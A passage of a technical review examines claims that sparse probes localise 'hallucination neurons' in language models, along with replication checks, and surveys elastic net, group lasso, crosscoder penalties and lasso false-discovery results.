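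The selected neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 7 to 38 percentage points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on non-existent things, where random neurons were 7.5 points ahead. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that H-Neurons did consistently better across all models and settings.

This is good evidence of detection, since the probe had seen only trivia questions in training. But beating random neurons is weak evidence of localisation, because the regression searched the whole network for useful neurons and should do better than an arbitrary choice. The comparison doesn't test whether an entirely different set would have done just as well. The random neurons also beat guessing on trivia by 6 to 18 points, so some of the signal is widespread.

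### What the original interventions showed

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, following a misleading text, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, or obeying a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give up correct answers first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the scaling changed the number of factual errors.

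They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. This could be right, but they report a random-neuron control only for detection, not for the interventions. Tripling the activations of any set of influential neurons might make a model less careful. They also acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

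### The replication and its five checks

Cavus and colleagues repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they fixed the penalty instead of tuning it and kept every neuron with a non-zero coefficient, including those more active on correct answers. They also counted refusals as wrong, so a question that the model declined ten times would go into the hallucination group. Their probes on Gemma selected between 4 and 10 of the 348,160 candidate neurons, while Gao and colleagues had selected about 35 in the same model.

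The probe detected hallucinations better than chance on all three question sets, but its performance varied widely. Cavus and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated case above a randomly chosen correct one. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, while guessing would give 0.5. They say the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC above 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is on a different scale.

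They then proposed five checks as a minimum standard for claims of localisation:

1. Find each selected neuron's strongest correlation with any unselected neuron.
2. Repeat the selection on resampled data and compare the sets.
3. Refit the probe with an L2 penalty and see whether the same neurons rank highest.
4. Intervene on the selected neurons and on random neurons from the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models and measure the overlap.

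The table shows Gemma's results for the first three. The ten TriviaQA neurons come from a second run of the experiment. The first run selected nine.

| Check | TriviaQA (10 neurons) | BioASQ (8) | NQ-Open (4) | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | more than about 30% |
| Mean Jaccard similarity between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
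| Overlap with the top of the L2 ranking | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron outside the set. Each neuron's strongest correlation ranged from 0.613 to 0.973. Chance is unlikely to explain these correlations, even with so many candidates. Among 348,160 independent Gaussian variables measured on 400 samples, the largest correlation with a given neuron would be about 0.24.

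But Cavus and colleagues do not report a baseline for how many randomly chosen neurons also have a partner correlated above 0.7. If nearly all do, the result reflects correlations across the network and is little evidence about how the L1 penalty selects neurons. Two neurons correlated at 0.7 also share only about half their variance, so one is not a copy of the other. At 0.973 they share 95%, and a small change in the data could easily lead the probe to select one instead of the other.

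The resampling results are consistent with this. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means they share about six. That is far above chance, so the selection reflects real signal, but several of the selected neurons change whenever the data change a little.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found almost the same value in a separate test of H-Neurons. Across 60 experiments on five models, they refitted each probe with five random seeds and found a mean similarity of 0.467. They took this to confirm that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues treat 0.47 as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, because Vaddi and Vaddi's concerns detection and Cavus and colleagues' concerns localisation.

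The disagreement between the L1 and L2 rankings is harder to interpret. Suppose ten neurons are copies of one another. An L1 probe might give one of them a coefficient of 1, while an L2 probe would give each about 0.1. An unrelated neuron with a coefficient of 0.3 would then rank below the chosen copy in the L1 ranking but above all ten in the L2 ranking. We would therefore expect correlated neurons to produce the low overlap, but this doesn't make the L2 ranking correct. Penalties that keep correlated variables together address the correlation more directly.

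### Different neurons, similar predictions

The TriviaQA and BioASQ probes share four neurons. The fifth check found that the TriviaQA and NQ-Open probes share one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open probes share none. Yet every probe ranked cases from the other datasets better than chance. The BioASQ probe scored an AUROC of 0.646 on NQ-Open, and the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ. The TriviaQA probe even did better on BioASQ, at 0.868, than on new trivia questions.

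If researchers can read a signal from two disjoint sets of neurons, neither set is the only place it is encoded. The transfer was also less useful in practice than these scores suggest. The BioASQ probe's ranking of cases carried over to the other two datasets, but its cut-off for labelling a case as hallucinated did not. Its balanced accuracy on those datasets (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was about 50%, no better than guessing.

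Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer across six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They concluded that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, their domains also differed in the type of task. The financial task was to classify the sentiment of a phrase and the code task was to spot vulnerable programs, so a "hallucination" in those domains was just a wrong label. Cavus and colleagues used open factual questions throughout, which may explain much of the difference in transfer. Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's test sets were also small, with as few as 26 cases.

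Neuron 4146 in layer 16 of Gemma appeared in both the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections, and again in MedGemma's BioASQ selection. That makes it a natural candidate for further tests, though some agreement is expected because MedGemma is a variant of Gemma. Cavus and colleagues did not zero this neuron on its own.

### The causal claim against its own table

Cavus and colleagues say that the intervention confirmed the original claim of causal control. Their results, as the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly, are these:

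| Condition | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Selected neurons zeroed | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2 | 50.4 |

On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than zeroing random neurons did, a difference of five answers on a 500-question test. Cavus and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but it compares zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention. It is evidence that zeroing these neurons has an effect, but zeroing other neurons may have one too. To test whether the effect is specific to the selected neurons, they would have to be compared directly with the random ones.

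MedGemma's results are even less convincing. Intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while zeroing the selected ones lowered it by only 0.9. Disturbing any set of neurons apparently produces differences of this size. A better test would draw many random sets and measure how often one has as large an effect as the selected set.

The direction of the effect also fits poorly with the claim that these neurons promote hallucination. The model answered fewer questions correctly without them, and doubling them lowered accuracy too, whereas one might expect removing them to reduce errors. This looks more like a mild general disturbance than control of a particular behaviour.

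There are two possible defences. Suppression might have turned some wrong answers into refusals, an improvement that the scoring would miss because it counts both as wrong. The probes also kept neurons with negative coefficients, so the selected set may have mixed neurons that accompany errors with neurons that accompany correct answers. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately, and intervening on each group of neurons separately, could settle both points. Cavus and colleagues say the most important gap is the lack of a test of general ability, since a model that had become worse at everything would also lose accuracy.

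Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect. When they zeroed the neurons selected for each domain in three models, the hallucination rate within the domain rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.316). Zeroing random neurons left the rate almost unchanged. They call H-Neurons diagnostic markers rather than causal levers. Their result doesn't directly contradict the original interventions, because those measured over-compliance. But the probe was trained to predict factual accuracy, and there is very little evidence that the neurons it selected control that.

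### A control from correlated partners

Random neurons are a weak control because most of them carry little information about the label, and they may also contribute less to their layers than the selected neurons do. If zeroing the selected neurons does more damage, that may only be because they are larger or more active.

A stronger control would use neurons that the probe left out but that correlate highly with the selected ones. These neurons carry much of the same information, and the probe might have selected them if it had been trained on a slightly different dataset. Ideally, they would also match the selected neurons in number, layer and average contribution.

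If zeroing the selected neurons and zeroing their correlated partners have the same effect, the behaviour depends on the wider group, and the L1 penalty picked only some of its members. If only zeroing the selected neurons has an effect, that would be real evidence for localisation, because the model would be using these neurons and not others that predict hallucinations almost as well. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones could give the same result in both cases.

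Partners may supply the same signal, so zeroing either group alone might do nothing. The experiment should therefore also zero both together. Neurons with correlated activity may also have different effects, since each has its own output weights and may push the layer's output in a different direction. Cavus and colleagues mention a control of this kind but leave it for future work, so nobody has yet run the comparison most relevant to whether H-Neurons are special.

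### How far the checks can be trusted

Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claims. They accept the claims about detection and control, but see the selected neurons as a sparse sample from a larger correlated structure. That view of the neurons is well supported, since the correlations, the resampling and the transfer between disjoint sets are all evidence for it.

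They describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled bounds. The BioASQ neurons fail the resampling check with an average similarity of 0.69, just below the 0.70 needed to pass. That average covers ten pairs of sets, all drawn from the same five fits, so it could easily move by more than 0.01. Five resamples are also too few to say much about any single neuron, because its selection frequency can only be a multiple of 20%. Neuron studies that use many more resamples can distinguish a neuron selected nearly every time from one selected half the time.

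The thresholds also differ in strictness. A similarity below 0.7 is a cause for concern between resamples of one dataset, but between datasets only a similarity at or near zero is. TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, a similarity of 0.286, which therefore counts as a success. A lower threshold between datasets is fair, but there is no evidence yet on how much lower it should be. Both tested models also belong to the Gemma 3 family, so we do not know what values the five checks would typically give in other networks.

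## Elastic net and group lasso

The shape of the lasso's penalty often makes it keep one neuron and drop its near copies, so one remedy is to change the penalty. The elastic net pulls the coefficients of correlated variables towards each other. The group lasso keeps or drops whole groups of variables, which the analyst must define in advance.

### Two identical variables

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the lasso penalty with a ridge penalty. In the notation used so far, the elastic net minimises

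½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁ + ½μ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and μ sets the strength of the ridge term. With μ = 0 this is the lasso.

Suppose two variables are exact copies, each has an inner product of 3 with the outcome, and λ = 0.5. The prediction depends only on the sum of their coefficients, and so does the lasso penalty as long as neither coefficient is negative. The lasso therefore fixes the sum at 2.5 but not how it is divided between the two variables. The pairs (2.5, 0), (1.25, 1.25) and (0.1, 2.4) are all solutions, and which one an analyst sees depends on the software.

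The ridge term breaks the tie because, among pairs of coefficients with the same sum, the equal pair has the smallest sum of squares. With μ = 1, both coefficients are 0.83. More generally, if m identical variables each have inner product c with the outcome, and c > λ, each gets a coefficient of (c − λ)/(m + μ).

### The grouping bound

For variables that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie bound the difference between the coefficients. At an elastic-net solution, a variable with a positive coefficient b has an inner product of λ + μb with the residual r. If variables i and j both have positive coefficients, subtracting one equation from the other removes λ:

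μ(bᵢ − bⱼ) = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀr

The columns have length one, so the length of xᵢ − xⱼ is √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is their correlation. The residual cannot be longer than y, since setting every coefficient to zero would then give a better fit. Therefore

|bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ (‖y‖/μ) √(2(1 − ρ))

The same bound holds if both coefficients are negative. It also holds if one of them is zero, so the elastic net can drop a near copy only when the partner's coefficient is small too. (The theorem as printed divides by the sum of the absolute values of y instead of its length. That makes it slightly weaker than what the proof establishes.)

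The bound is useful only for very high correlations. No coefficient can exceed ‖y‖/μ, so we can express the bound as a share of that maximum. It is 23% at a correlation of 0.973, the highest Cavus and colleagues found between a selected and an unselected neuron. It rises to 77% at 0.7, their cut-off for a strong correlation, and to 100% at 0.5, where it rules out nothing. The elastic net may still keep moderately correlated neurons together, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

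### More shrinkage and larger selected sets

The ridge term also shrinks variables that have no copies. With the same λ and μ, a lone variable whose inner product with the outcome is 3 gets a coefficient of 1.25, half its lasso coefficient. Zou and Hastie call this version the naive elastic net, and they correct it by multiplying every coefficient by 1 + μ. The lone variable's coefficient then returns to 2.5, but the coefficients of the two identical variables rise to 1.67 each, and their total of 3.33 is larger than the least-squares total of 3. The correction doesn't change which variables the method selects or how it ranks them.

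The selected sets also tend to be larger. When there are more variables than samples, the lasso selects at most n of them, while the elastic net has no such limit. On a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 genes and 38 training samples, Zou and Hastie's elastic net selected 45 genes and classified all 34 test samples correctly. They also compared the two methods in four simulations with 50 datasets each:

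| Relevant variables | Selected by lasso (median) | Selected by elastic net (median) | Lasso error | Elastic-net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 5 | 6 | 3.06 | 2.51 |
| 8 of 8 | 6 | 7 | 3.87 | 3.16 |
| 20 of 40 | 24 | 27 | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| 15 of 40, in three groups of near copies | 11 | 16 | 46.6 | 34.5 |

The elastic net predicted better than the lasso in every simulation. In the last one, which Zou and Hastie designed to need grouped selection, it also selected close to the right number of variables. In the third, though, a typical elastic-net fit contained at least seven irrelevant variables, against at least four for the lasso. Zou and Hastie report only how many variables each method selected, so we can't tell how many of the 16 that the elastic net selected in the last simulation were relevant.

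### The elastic net's irrepresentable condition

Repeating the derivation of the lasso's condition with the ridge term included gives

|C₂₁ (C₁₁ + μI)⁻¹ (sign(β₁) + (μ/λ)β₁)| ≤ 1, in each entry

where I is the identity matrix. The ridge term has two opposing effects here. Adding μI makes the inverse smaller, and guarantees that it exists even if two relevant variables are copies. But the term (μ/λ)β₁ usually makes the value larger, because the ridge penalty takes more signal out of the large coefficients and leaves it in the residual for irrelevant variables to fit.

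*The adaptive Gril estimator with a diverging number of parameters* (2013) correctly describes this condition as weaker than the lasso's, since a tiny μ satisfies it whenever the lasso's condition holds with some margin. But the practical gain may be small. In *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p ≫ n*, Jia and Yu (2010) found cases where only the elastic net can select the true model, but they warn that where the lasso cannot, the elastic net very likely cannot either.

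In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example, neither the lasso nor the elastic net can select the right variables. With true coefficients (2, 3, 0), the elastic net's value in the irrepresentable condition is ⅔(2 + 5μ/λ)/(1 + μ). This can fall to 1 only if λ is above 10/3, but a λ that large sets every coefficient to zero.

The elastic net can fail where the lasso succeeds. Suppose neuron A has a true coefficient of 3, neuron B is irrelevant but correlates with A at 0.95, and λ = 0.5. The lasso's value is 0.95, which is below 1, so with enough data it leaves B out. The elastic net's value is 0.95(1 + 6μ)/(1 + μ), which passes 1 once μ exceeds about 0.011, so even a slight ridge penalty brings B in. Including B is a mistake if the aim is to find the support, but it is the intended result if the aim is to find everything that carries A's signal, so replacing the lasso with the elastic net in a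 probe also changes the question being asked.

In *Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator*, Zhu, Adjakossa and colleagues (2021) simulated data in which the relevant variables had correlations of 0.3 with one another and 0.5 with the irrelevant ones. Both conditions failed in every case. Their method first transforms the variables to remove the correlations, and it satisfied a generalised condition in every case. Both their method and the elastic net found all the relevant variables, but theirs had fewer false positives. However, they chose the penalties for both methods using the true support, which is unknown in real data. The transformation also requires the correlation matrix of all the variables, which for the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B has about 60 billion distinct entries.

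### How a whole group enters or leaves

The group lasso suits cases where the analyst already knows which variables belong together. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed it for problems such as a categorical variable that a regression represents with several columns. It minimises

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ √p_g ‖b_g‖₂

The sum runs over the groups. Group g has p_g variables, b_g is the vector of their coefficients, and ‖b_g‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If every group has one variable, this is the lasso.

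Suppose that the columns within each group are orthonormal. Let S_g be the vector of inner products between the group's variables and whatever part of y the other groups leave unexplained. Yuan and Lin show that

b_g = (1 − λ√p_g / ‖S_g‖) S_g

if the bracket is positive, and that b_g is zero otherwise. So a group enters when the root mean square of its inner products exceeds λ. With λ = 1, a group of two variables with inner products 3 and 1 gets coefficients of 1.66 and 0.55, while the lasso would give 2 and 0.

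A selected group keeps all its variables because the length of b_g has a corner only where the whole vector is zero. When the other coefficients in the group are nonzero, the penalty is almost flat around zero in any single coefficient, like a ridge penalty.

A badly chosen group can make the group lasso drop a strong variable. If a variable with an inner product of 3 is grouped with 15 others whose inner products are zero, the group's root mean square is 0.75. At λ = 1, the group lasso drops all sixteen, although the lasso would give the strong variable a coefficient of 2. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, likewise prove an advantage over the lasso only when the groups match the true pattern of coefficients.

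Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, compromise by penalising both the length of each group's coefficient vector and the absolute values of the individual coefficients. In the orthonormal case, the method soft-thresholds each coefficient and then tests what remains of the group. It can therefore select part of a group, but the analyst must choose two penalty strengths.

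### Genes that belong to several pathways

Biologists have compiled databases that group genes into pathways, which are sets of genes that take part in the same process, but a gene can belong to several pathways. Jacob, Obozinski and Vert (2009), in *Group Lasso with Overlap and Graph Lasso*, show why the ordinary group lasso penalty can fail to select whole groups when they overlap. Suppose the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Dropping the second group sets the coefficients of variables 2 and 3 to zero, which leaves only variable 1, so the method cannot select {1, 2} on its own.

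They solve this by giving each group its own copy of each of its variables and applying the group lasso to the enlarged table. Variable 2 then has two coefficients, one for each group that contains it, and its total coefficient is their sum. Dropping the group {2, 3} removes only that group's copy of variable 2, so the selected variables form a union of groups.

The group lasso still needs an irrepresentable condition. Jacob and colleagues derive one that limits how strongly each irrelevant group may relate to the relevant variables, and with one variable per group it reduces to the lasso's. When the groups are correct, the benefit can still be large. One simulation had 82 variables in ten overlapping groups, and the support was the union of two groups. With 50 samples, their method found the exact support in up to 92% of runs, while the lasso never found it with fewer than 100 samples.

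On real data, the new method mostly made the results easier to interpret. Jacob and colleagues used gene expression in 295 breast tumours to predict metastasis, with 637 known pathways as groups. The new method's classification error was 36% and the lasso's was 38%, a difference within the variation between the three cross-validation folds. The lasso selected genes from 148, 58 and 183 pathways in those folds, and the new method selected genes from 6, 5 and 78. The new method usually involved far fewer pathways, but the number still depended on the fold.

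They also tried treating each pair of linked genes in a gene network as a group, to favour connected genes. The selected genes formed connected clusters averaging about 1.3 genes, compared with about 1.0 for the lasso, and most of the genes were still isolated.

### Fourteen methods on six breast cancer datasets

Cun and Fröhlich (2012), in *Prognostic gene signatures for patient stratification in breast cancer*, compared fourteen ways of selecting genes on six datasets of 159 to 286 patients each. Eight of the methods used pathways or protein interactions. The task was to predict whether the cancer would return or spread within five years. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times and recorded how well each method predicted and how often it selected each gene.

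Biological knowledge did not improve prediction on average. Methods that used it significantly outperformed an average of 3.6 of the thirteen other methods, while methods that did not use it outperformed 4.2. The two best methods each significantly outperformed nine others. One was an elastic-net classifier that used no biological knowledge, and the other was a simple method that averages the expression of all the genes in a pathway.

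The methods ranked differently on stability, with the elastic net fourth. The most stable by far was a network-based classifier that uses a penalty to select connected genes together, but it predicted significantly better than only one other method. Part of its stability came from a preliminary filter that discarded genes with little variation. Cun and Fröhlich suggest that when many correlated genes all predict the outcome, a method that always picks the same one is more stable without being more accurate.

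They also checked whether the selected genes included known disease genes, pathways and drug targets. Several network-based methods did very well, but the comparison favours them because methods that start from existing knowledge tend to return results that agree with it. The best one prioritises genes with many connections, and Cun and Fröhlich point out that such genes are often well studied and already linked to disease.

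The study doesn't test Jacob and colleagues' method directly, because none of the fourteen was the overlapping group lasso. It does suggest that good groups are more likely to make a selection stable and readable than to improve its predictions.

### Elastic nets in neural networks

Interpretability researchers adopted the elastic net early. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained elastic-net classifiers to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, then ranked neurons by the size of their coefficients. The neurons were coordinates of the hidden states of recurrent translation and language models.

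Like an L2 probe, the elastic net spreads weight across correlated neurons. If neurons are ranked by coefficient size, a neuron that is uncorrelated with the group and predicts the label less well can therefore rank above all of its members. A cut-off on the ranking may then remove the group, even though the elastic net selected it. Adding up the coefficients of correlated neurons before ranking would avoid this.

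In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) used the elastic net to refit the final layer of an image classifier, keeping the rest fixed, so that each class depended on a small number of units that a person could inspect. The selected units control the refitted model's output by construction, which is not guaranteed for units selected by a probe. But the original model's final layer may have used many other units. Other researchers have since added a ridge term to sparse autoencoders or used an elastic net to find neurons associated with false citations.

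### Crosscoders and the sum of decoder norms

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder variant that learns one set of latents for two models, or for several layers of one model. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model or layer. Researchers use crosscoders to study what fine-tuning changes. If a latent's decoder vector has length zero in the original model, they may conclude that fine-tuning introduced the concept the latent represents.

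This looks like a natural use for the group lasso, with a latent's two directions as the group. The usual penalty is different. If zⱼ is the activation of latent j, and uⱼ and vⱼ are its decoder directions in the base model and the chat model, the two penalties on one input are:

- usual crosscoder: λ Σ zⱼ (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)
- true group penalty: λ Σ zⱼ √(‖uⱼ‖² + ‖vⱼ‖²)

The sum of lengths treats each model's direction as a separate group, so it can set one to zero and keep the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model.

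The first, which they call complete shrinkage, is another case of soft-thresholding. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, its latent has an activation of 1, and λ = 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the usual penalty gives decoder lengths of 1.5 and 0, so the concept seems absent from the base model. The group penalty gives 1.51 and 0.38, which preserves the ratio of four to one.

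The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only latent and one or more separate latents for the base model. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, the usual penalty is λ(1 + 1) for one shared latent and λ + λ for two separate latents, so it favors neither, just as the lasso favors neither of two identical variables. The group penalty would be only 1.41λ for the shared latent and 2λ for the separate ones.

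### Testing the chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the usual penalty on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They classed 3,176 latents as chat-only because the base direction was at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. For each of these latents, they found the constant by which to multiply its chat contribution to best explain the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding constant for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to chat.

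Minder and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt and the part it had missed. A concept in the missed part suggests shrinkage, and one in the rebuilt part suggests decoupling. Most of the 3,176 latents failed at least one of the two tests. Minder and colleagues chose the cut-offs themselves (0.5 for the rebuilt part and 0.2 for the missed part), but at every cut-off they tried, more of the top 3,176 latents passed in a second crosscoder that used BatchTopK. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps only the largest activations in each batch, so two separate latents use up two places where a shared one needs only one.

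An intervention supported this. It added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. For the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the usual penalty, decoder length did not identify the more useful half.

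Yet when Minder and colleagues added all the latents, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 78% at the start of a response and 59% over the whole response. Both captured the difference between the models, but only one labelled it correctly. The evidence comes mainly from small models, though similar effects appeared in Llama 3 models. Minder and colleagues didn't try the true group penalty. It would remove the two causes described here, but it might cause the opposite error, because merging a chat-only latent with an unrelated base-only latent that is often active at the same time would also reduce the penalty.

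### Where groups would come from in a network

A crosscoder's design determines its groups, since each latent has one direction per model. Neurons have no natural grouping like this, and there is no equivalent of a pathway database for them.

The architecture offers some candidate groups, such as layers and attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words). Yuan and Lin prove that, for orthonormal variables, the group lasso gives the same result whichever set of perpendicular axes describes a group. It could therefore select an attention head without assuming that the head's individual coordinates mean anything. But grouping by architecture may separate neurons that belong together. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Each lies in a different layer, so grouping by layer would put each one among thousands of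 unrelated neurons, which could easily hide it.

Researchers could instead group neurons by how strongly their activations correlate, much like the clusters in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*. These groups would depend on the texts used, since two neurons that correlate on trivia questions may not correlate on computer code. Grouping neurons by their output weights could produce different groups. A graph method like Jacob and colleagues' could use the network's own connections as links, but a feedforward layer connects nearly every input to every output, so researchers would have to decide which weights are large enough to count as links.

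Biologists built their pathways largely from experiments other than the ones they later analysed. The nearest equivalent for a network would be to form the groups using interventions or a separate collection of text, then fix them before using the labelled data to select among them. Comparing the results with those from random groups of the same sizes would show whether the grouping contributed anything.

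## Shrinkage, false discoveries and the choice of penalty

The elastic net and the group lasso address problems caused by correlated variables. But the lasso also selects irrelevant variables when all the variables are independent, the noise is tiny and every relevant coefficient is large. It shrinks the coefficients of the relevant variables, which leaves part of their signal in the residual, and then selects irrelevant variables to fit that signal.

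### False discoveries among independent variables

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 samples of 1,000 independent Gaussian variables in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. Two hundred variables had a true coefficient of 4, the others had 0, and the noise had standard deviation 1. This should be an easy problem. Ordinary least squares gives every variable a non-zero coefficient, but the 200 largest almost certainly belong to the relevant variables.

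The lasso did much worse. Across 100 simulated datasets, it had found on average only 32 of the 200 relevant variables when the first irrelevant one entered. By the time it had found all 200, the false discovery proportion (the share of selected variables that are irrelevant) averaged 15%, or about 35 irrelevant variables. The number of irrelevant variables ranged from 22 to 54 across the datasets.

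We can roughly reproduce the figure of 35. Suppose the lasso has selected exactly the 200 relevant variables. The noise in y is negligible here, so the residual is λ R C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁), the signal that shrinkage removed. Each relevant variable contributes a piece of length about λ to this residual, and the pieces point in nearly unrelated directions, so their sum behaves like noise, which Su and colleagues call shrinkage noise. The inner product of the shrinkage noise with an irrelevant variable has a standard deviation of about λ√(s/(n − s − 1)), where s is the number of relevant variables and n is the number of samples. Here that is 0.5λ. An irrelevant variable enters if its inner product exceeds λ, or two standard deviations, in absolute value. About 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant variables, or 35, do.

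Larger true coefficients would not help, because their size does not appear in this calculation. Reducing λ doesn't help either, since λ cancels here as it does in the irrepresentable condition. Earlier on the path, the residual is even larger because it also contains the full signal of every relevant variable the lasso has not yet selected.

Su and colleagues say that logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the usual sparse probe, has the same problem. So does ranking each variable by its own inner product with the outcome. If all 200 coefficients equal M and the columns have length one, these inner products average M for relevant variables and zero for irrelevant ones, but the two groups overlap because each has a standard deviation of about 0.44M. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar ranking in their preliminary filter, which kept the neurons whose average activations differed most between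 classes.

### The trade-off and its limits

Su and colleagues prove that the lasso cannot avoid this trade-off in large problems of this kind, where the numbers of samples and variables grow together at a fixed ratio and the share of relevant variables stays fixed. For any share of the relevant variables that the lasso finds, the false discovery proportion has a minimum above zero. This holds however strong the coefficients are, even with no noise and even if the analyst chooses λ after seeing the data.

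The minimum rises when more of the variables are relevant or when there are fewer samples per variable. For the dimensions of the simulation, the formula gives about 15% once the lasso has found all the relevant variables, which matches the observed average. In harder problems the lasso cannot find them all. For example, with 0.3 samples per variable and 15% of the variables relevant, it finds at most about 68% of the relevant ones at any useful λ.

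Wainwright, by contrast, proved that the lasso can recover the support exactly. The two results are compatible because his applies to much sparser problems. For independent variables, his formula would require about 2,900 samples to recover 200 relevant variables among 1,000. With 1,010 samples, exact recovery is possible only up to about 68 relevant variables. When s is small enough relative to n, the shrinkage noise is too weak to push any irrelevant variable above λ.

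The lasso can still select irrelevant variables near the threshold. In another simulation, Su and colleagues used 250 samples and 1,000 variables, 18 of them relevant, with coefficients about nine times the noise. A common simplification of the threshold, s < n/(2 log p), just allows 18 relevant variables, although the fuller formula requires 267 samples. The false discovery proportion averaged 13.4% when the lasso had found all 18. Without noise, it averaged 1.7%, and the lasso recovered the support exactly in 75% of runs.

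Gao and colleagues used 4,000 samples to find H-Neurons. If the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B were independent, the formula implies that this would be enough to identify roughly 150 relevant ones. But the accuracy of Gurnee and colleagues' falsehood probe kept rising until it used about 1,024 neurons. Identifying that many would take about 27,000 samples, even if the neurons were independent.

### The penalty that predicts best

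Analysts usually choose λ by testing how well the fitted model predicts new data. This tends to select too many variables, because a λ large enough to exclude the irrelevant ones also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones and makes the predictions worse.

*A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection* (Leng, Lin and Wahba, 2006) analyses the case of orthonormal variables of which only one is relevant. Suppose its true coefficient is 3, and least squares estimates it at 2.8 and the coefficient of an irrelevant variable at 0.3. Setting λ = 0.3 removes the irrelevant variable but shrinks the relevant coefficient to 2.5, for a squared error of 0.25. The error is smallest at λ = 0.05, which gives coefficients of 2.75 and 0.25 and a squared error of 0.125, so the lasso that predicts best keeps the irrelevant variable. If least squares had overestimated the relevant coefficient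 at 3.4, λ = 0.4 would have given the true coefficients, 3 and 0.

In general, the best λ for prediction selects the right model only if least squares overestimates the relevant coefficient by more than the size of every irrelevant coefficient's estimate. With d variables, the probability of this is 1/(2d), or 5% for ten variables. This probability doesn't depend on the sample size, because more data shrink the irrelevant estimates relative to the true coefficient but reduce the best λ for prediction at the same rate. In simulations with two or four variables, some of them correlated, Leng and colleagues found that the lasso selected the right set in only 9% to 27% of datasets, and 4,000 samples were no better than 40.

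The problem gets worse with more variables. *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proves that, with one relevant variable among a growing number of independent irrelevant ones, the λ that predicts best selects the wrong set with probability approaching 1, while a larger λ can recover the right one. The paper also notes that cross-validation can choose the right set for best-subset selection, which does not shrink coefficients, if the validation set is a suitable size.

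These theorems do not apply directly to a probe tuned on validation accuracy, because they concern squared error in linear regression. Shrinkage probably harms classification accuracy less, since shrinking every coefficient and the intercept by the same percentage would leave all the predicted labels unchanged. But the lasso subtracts roughly the same amount from each coefficient, so the coefficients of weaker neurons shrink by a larger percentage, and a smaller λ may improve accuracy by restoring them. Accuracy may also barely change over a wide range of λ, in which case tuning on a small validation set amounts to picking almost at random among very different sets of neurons.

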